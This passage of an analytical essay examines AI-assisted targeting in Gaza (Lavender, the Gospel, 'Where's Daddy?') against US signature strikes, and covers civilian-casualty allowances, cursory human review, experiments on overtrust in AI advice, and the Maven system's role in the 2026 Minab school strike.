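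Further checks seem to have been feasible in some cases. Practice varied between units, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, according to three officers, it was enough that Lavender listed him. The army denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

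### The critics' comparisons

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who worked on the Snowden documents, called Lavender "an AI for Signature Strikes" in Forever Wars' *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that Lavender and signature strikes both target people whose patterns resemble those of known targets. He also objects to describing Lavender's bad matches as errors, because the software applied its operators' loose definitions on a huge scale. For example, one of +972's sources said that Lavender marked some minors because being over 17 "was not a condition".

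Ackerman is right about the definitions, but the comparison is weaker on whether the targets' identities were known. Unlike many of the CIA's targets, the people on Lavender's list were reportedly identifiable, and the army could link them to phones and home addresses.

Political theorist Elke Schwarz focuses on the reported check that a listed target was male. Writing in The Conversation, she says that one of Lavender's key equations seems to have been "male equals militant", and likens this to an American mandate that "all military-aged males are potential targets". The wording overstates both sides of the comparison. Lavender did not mark every man in Gaza, and the officers used the check to remove women from an existing list. But when a man was listed by mistake, they had to confirm only that he was male.

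The American rule that Becker and Shane reported was a way of counting the dead. Heller's *Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) likewise went further by introducing it as the administration's definition of a combatant. Schwarz's comparison has better support in Heller's lecture, which treated military-age men in a terrorist area as one of the signatures used to choose targets. Schwarz adds that AI makes the selection much faster.

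Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, makes a different argument about the Gospel in an essay from early 2024. She argues that the purpose of data-driven targeting in Gaza became speed, rather than the precision its supporters had long promised. She quotes an Israeli army spokesman as saying that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". He was talking about the bombing in general, so the remark is only indirect evidence about the software.

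Suchman also argues that outsiders do not know what assumptions lie behind categories such as "military objects" and "persons of interest". Schmitt partly answers this by explaining that Israeli analysts are supposed to apply the treaty definition of a military objective. But the army has not published the procedure that turns this definition into working criteria, so outsiders cannot check how the criteria apply to a family home.

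The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett have since developed the argument about widening categories in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). They argue that behavioural patterns and risk scores are expanding what armies regard as targetable, which may increase the number of targets without improving their quality. They do not discuss signature strikes, but their concern about software flagging a suspicious "pattern of life" is similar to Heller's concern about evidence. They also warn that states start weighing civilian deaths before they have done the slower work of verifying the target.

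### How each system compares

| Practice | Does the attacker know who the target is? | What the attacker infers | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature strike in Pakistan | Often not | That his behaviour makes him a militant | Distinction, and whether the law of war applies |
| Lavender | Usually | That he belongs to an armed group | Distinction and doubt |
| The Gospel | The target is a building | That the building has a military use | Whether it is a military objective |
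| "Where's Daddy?" | Usually | That he is at home | Precautions and proportionality |

A man's role makes him a lawful target, whether or not the attacker knows his name. Soldiers may lawfully fire at enemies they cannot name, and knowing a civilian's name and address does not make him a target. Lavender reportedly inferred a man's role from patterns, much as the CIA did in signature strikes. Knowing his name does make it easier to look for other evidence, which strengthens the duty to check.

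Schmitt describes Lavender as a database that gathers existing intelligence about a person and does not itself identify militants. If he is right, an attack on a listed man looks more like a personality strike, possibly on thin evidence, than a signature strike. Schmitt acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army uses the system, and the Israeli commander's 2023 lecture suggests that it does identify militants. Kingsley supports part of each account. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases of suspected militants, one of them code-named Lavender, while three officers said that some units treated a listing as proof.

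The American strikes most like those based on the Gospel are attacks on suspected al-Qaeda compounds. Heller accepted known compounds as lawful targets, but said that a compound with mainly civilian uses is a target only while fighters use it for military purposes. A militant's family home does not become a military objective just because he sleeps there. The army may argue that he is the target and that the harm to his family is incidental, but that argument depends on evidence about him, which the Gospel's assessment of the building cannot replace.

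"Where's Daddy?" is the least like a signature strike, because it locates people the army has already chosen, as the older use of pattern-of-life analysis did. Even if it has identified every target correctly, an army that waits until a man is with his children has to explain why it could not attack him somewhere else.

Israel and Hamas were plainly fighting an armed conflict, whereas it was disputed whether the law of war covered each American strike in Pakistan and Yemen. Heller's human rights objection therefore has much less force in Gaza, but his objections about distinction still apply. Israel also controlled Gaza's phone networks and could gather the kind of evidence the US often lacked in Pakistan. But Hamas runs a government as well as an army, so its police and civil servants may have many innocent links to its fighters.

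### How much of the harm comes from policy

In August 2014 the Israeli air force targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers phoned his neighbours, then the air force dropped a small warning projectile on the house, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 it bombed him without warning at his siblings' home. The strike killed him and 20 relatives, one of them a two-month-old baby. By then the army had changed its rules, and nothing in Kingsley's account suggests that it had mistaken who he was.

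An order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten. The order also allowed attacks on the lowest-ranking fighters. Targets now included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. By Heller's reasoning, a lookout might be a lawful target because he gathers military intelligence, but a money changer would not.

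Officers told +972 Magazine that the Israeli army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. One said the number dropped to five after the first week and later rose again. For strikes on some senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. By comparison, General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the US campaign against Islamic State, said that the allowance for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. He was describing the US military's war in Iraq and Syria, not the CIA's in Pakistan.

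A fixed allowance for civilian deaths does not in itself break the law if officers use it as a ceiling and still weigh each strike. +972's sources said they applied the allowance to junior operatives without weighing individual cases. The Israeli army says it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm for every target.

An example shows how much the allowance for bystander deaths matters. Suppose that each of ten strikes on junior operatives kills 15 bystanders, and that one of the ten targets is not a militant. The strikes kill 151 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent one strike and save 16 civilians, leaving 135 dead. Many strikes killed fewer people than the limit allowed, but perfect identification would still prevent about a tenth of the civilian deaths unless there were very few bystanders.

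The timing also points to policy, since the order came on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the army reportedly approved the general use of Lavender's list. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch says more broadly that the technology is a problem but that how armies use it comes down to "human decisions". Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues that AI gives cover for mass killing, partly because officials can adjust threshold values to widen the range of targets.

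Software may still have made the policy workable. The army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Under its older procedure, staff built a case against each target, which suited a list of a few dozen people. According to Kingsley, the air force went through much of its vetted list within days. Some people familiar with the army's practices believe automation enabled the higher civilian toll by making it easier to produce many targets quickly, the NZ Herald reported.

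How much Lavender contributed to the harm depends on timing, about which +972's sources disagree. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it was ending just as the army approved the list. Another said that a few weeks later, around the time of the ground invasion, the army added everyone Lavender had marked to its tracking systems. Policy explains nearly all of the harm if the first source is right, but if the second is right, the software helped to keep the campaign going after the army had used up its older targets.

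### The case for the software as a lawful aid

Schmitt sees nothing inherently unlawful in either the Gospel or Lavender. Software that gathers everything known about a person or building makes intelligence staff less likely to miss a report that would have shown a target to be a civilian. He suggests that failing to use such a system could sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions. The argument depends on analysts using the time they save to examine the target more carefully, and the benefit disappears if commanders use that time to demand more targets.

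Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, reaches a similar position from a more critical starting point. A crude profile might select men of fighting age connected to someone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. He writes that killing on that basis alone would be "reckless and undeniably criminal", but that analysts could usefully start from the same list. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan say the army works this way, with senior intelligence officers and legal advisers reviewing the recommendations and sometimes rejecting them.

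Elliott suggests that the army and the officers may both be telling the truth, because the army describes how the process should work and the officers describe what happened in the first weeks. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that Elliott had trusted anonymous sources too readily and that the army might equally have used the technology to reduce harm to civilians. Kingsley's later interviews were also largely anonymous but far more numerous, and they favour Elliott's reading, since at least eight officers said the amount of checking varied from unit to unit.

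## What human approval can and cannot catch

An Israeli intelligence officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had listed, mainly to confirm the target was a man. He and his colleagues at first looked for signs of software error, but later they only listened for a male voice. Common Dreams quoted B. as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Such formal approval, given without a real check of the grounds for a decision, is called rubber-stamping.

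Listening to a voice can reveal that a listed man's phone now belongs to a woman, but not that he gave it to his son or brother. B. said that such handovers caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The voice also can't show that the man is a namesake, a civil defence worker or someone who has left Hamas. If, for illustration, a fifth of the 3,700 people whom Lavender may have listed wrongly were women, removing all of them would lower the false-discovery rate only from 10% to about 8%.

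Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 37,000 hours at one hour each. One of +972's sources defended the quick approvals by saying, "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target." But about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre early in the war, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. Divided among them, an hour per name comes to 123 hours each, or about ten twelve-hour shifts. It would have taken longer because they had other work, including the Gospel's recommendations, but the army could probably still have given every name an hour within weeks if it had accepted a slower campaign.

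### The dispute over the 20 seconds

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes a much more careful process in a statement it last updated in October 2026. An analyst must independently examine the basis for any suggestion from the software, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike. An army spokesman had said in April 2024 that every target needs the approval of both an intelligence officer and a field commander (UPI, 2024).

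The army's statement leaves out how long analysts spend on a target and how many suggestions they reject. Several approvals add little if every approver relies on the same summary. The Post reported that analysts could open the information behind a prediction, but that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. A former senior official said that "everything was treated as the same."

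In a footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They cite the Post's investigation, which found that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours.

However, the same investigation supports much of B.'s account. Two people told the Post that at the start of the war the army cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Some reviews were therefore probably as cursory as B. described, which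 fits the differences between units that Kingsley found.

### Why a reviewer might approve a bad target

The hurried reviews may have several causes, which need different remedies. RUSI attributes them to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues add that an army's own procedures may require people to put too much trust in software, in which case the fault lies with senior officers.

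| Cause | What would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers accept bad advice even with enough time and evidence to reject it | Training, and software that asks for the reviewer's own judgement first |
| A quota or time limit | Reviewers catch more errors when they have longer | More staff or fewer targets |
| An order to accept the output | Reviewers approve people they have doubts about because the rules allow it | New rules, and accountability for whoever wrote the old ones |

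An order best explains the short reviews B. described. According to +972, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. Lack of time seems a weaker explanation for B.'s own reviews, because he said he approved dozens of targets a day, and at 20 seconds each, even 90 would take only half an hour.

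Automation bias may have contributed, since B.'s team checked less as it came to rely on the software. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. But a reviewer who has heard that the list is 90% correct, and who can check only the target's voice, isn't necessarily biased if he approves every man on it. He can't tell which names are wrong, so training him to be more sceptical would not help much.

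### What the experiments measured

There is little direct evidence on how soldiers respond to advice from AI. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They also told participants that the adviser either had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

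The main analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could verify the answer from the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to bad advice, as a share of all the trials analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to bad advice, as a share of trials with bad advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after good advice, as a share of all the trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

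The rates in the first row are low partly because the advice was good in about half the trials, so nobody could make this mistake in them. The second row excludes those trials and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. On both measures, the cadets made the mistake about half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as "algorithm aversion", or unjustified distrust of a machine, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. The figures don't support that conclusion well. The researchers counted any failure to switch answers as rejecting the advice, and the trial counts suggest that they included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Many of the people who "rejected" good advice were therefore probably right already.

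The cadets' results are still encouraging. They switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. But they were students answering a survey, and the design cannot show whether their training explains the difference.

The task also differs from reviewing a Lavender score because a cadet who doubts the AI can look at the wing again. No picture shows whether a man belongs to Hamas, so a reviewer has to find and weigh other intelligence. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of this analysis because one feature was completely hidden and participants could not verify the advice by eye. Those rounds more closely resemble the reviewer's task.

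Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a task with that kind of uncertainty. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which one it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile, and they got no feedback on whether they had been right.

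When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% and 65.0% of trials, but when the robot disagreed, their final answers were right in only 53.8% and 41.3%. A humanlike robot made little difference, since people reversed 65.1% of the time even when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box.

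These rates are much higher than the cadets' 8.3%, but they cover only cases where the machine disagreed. In the aircraft study, bad advice sometimes agreed with a first answer that was already wrong. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, bad advice overturned a correct answer in very roughly 11% of cases for cadets and 35% for the public. Much of the remaining gap may be because answers in the drone task were hard to check.

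Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble real military targeting, and their participants were not soldiers. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot rule out that some participants would have deferred to any second opinion. Most participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Following it was reasonable given that belief, but dangerous because nothing in the task could correct the belief.

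People seem warier of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, no participant who received a robot's advice described following it blindly. One called the system "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice". This distinction offers little protection against Lavender, because officers received its output as intelligence.

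### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States faces similar problems with the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Maven is a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options for a person to accept or reject. It analyses images and combines them with other intelligence. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

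Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The system may have improved since then. A high approval rate for its suggestions would not show that officers were checking them well. Approving 95% of suggestions is reassuring if about 95% are sound, but if only 60% are, officers are approving many bad ones.

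On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article based on a Bloomberg investigation. The military appears to have mistaken the school for part of a neighbouring base, and nobody who approved the target caught the error. Nothing published suggests that analysts had misread anyone's pattern of life, so this was not a signature strike.

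Early accounts blamed people for the strike on a school in Iran. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was used with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that public information showed a school on the site and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old images with new ones.

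Three sources later told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the failure was the opposite of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar failure in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

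Bloomberg reported in September 2026, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French article about the same investigation, names Maven as the system. Its headline and Erfan's both present AI as the main cause, which goes further than the findings the two pieces describe. Outlook India reported the same month that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

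These explanations are largely compatible. Nearly all start with old intelligence and differ mainly on why nobody updated it. Officers may have trusted Maven too much or ignored its warnings because they were in a hurry, and they could have done both on different occasions. The public can't yet judge how much each mattered. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month, but in October the Pentagon was planning to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

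### What a real check would require

A reviewer can catch only the errors that the available evidence reveals. At Minab, an officer who had only the old file could have studied it for a day and still approved the strike. Walker-Munro argues in *Superior Orders* that procedures must let people question data from a machine and supplement it with other surveillance. For a Lavender listing, the reviewer would need to see the reports and intercepts behind the score, with their dates. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. These methods reduced overtrust in a study of meal planning, but the researchers had not tested them on decisions to kill.

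Extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to examine and commanders delay strikes on unchecked targets. Before the war, Israeli analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Suppose a second source wrongly confirms one in five people listed by mistake and correctly confirms nine in ten militants. If 10% of 37,000 names are wrong, requiring that second source would cut the wrong names from 3,700 to 740 and the false-discovery rate to 2.4%. It would also remove 3,330 real militants from the list, which commanders under pressure may refuse to accept.

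Checking a second source helps only if it is independent of the first. If a man has given his phone to his brother, his call records and location data will both be wrong for the same reason. Even an independent source can seem to confirm a mistake by chance, as one did before the Kabul strike.

Reviewers also need the power to stop a strike until someone has answered their objection. Former Israeli commanders told the Post that the army's focus on technology had weakened a "culture of warning" in which junior analysts could easily brief top commanders. Its signals intelligence unit had also removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to AI. An army could test whether reviewers use their power by slipping known mistakes into the list and counting how many they reject.

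Audits after strikes would show which errors the human approvers missed, if investigators do not count unidentified dead men as militants by default. Armies can also check their software in advance. An internal Israeli audit found that some of the army's Arabic-language tools misinterpreted key slang. But investigators also need control over what happens to their findings. The Pentagon gave the Minab inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which had run the war. Lawmakers cited in a CNN report carried by KEYT said that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command was still holding it in July.
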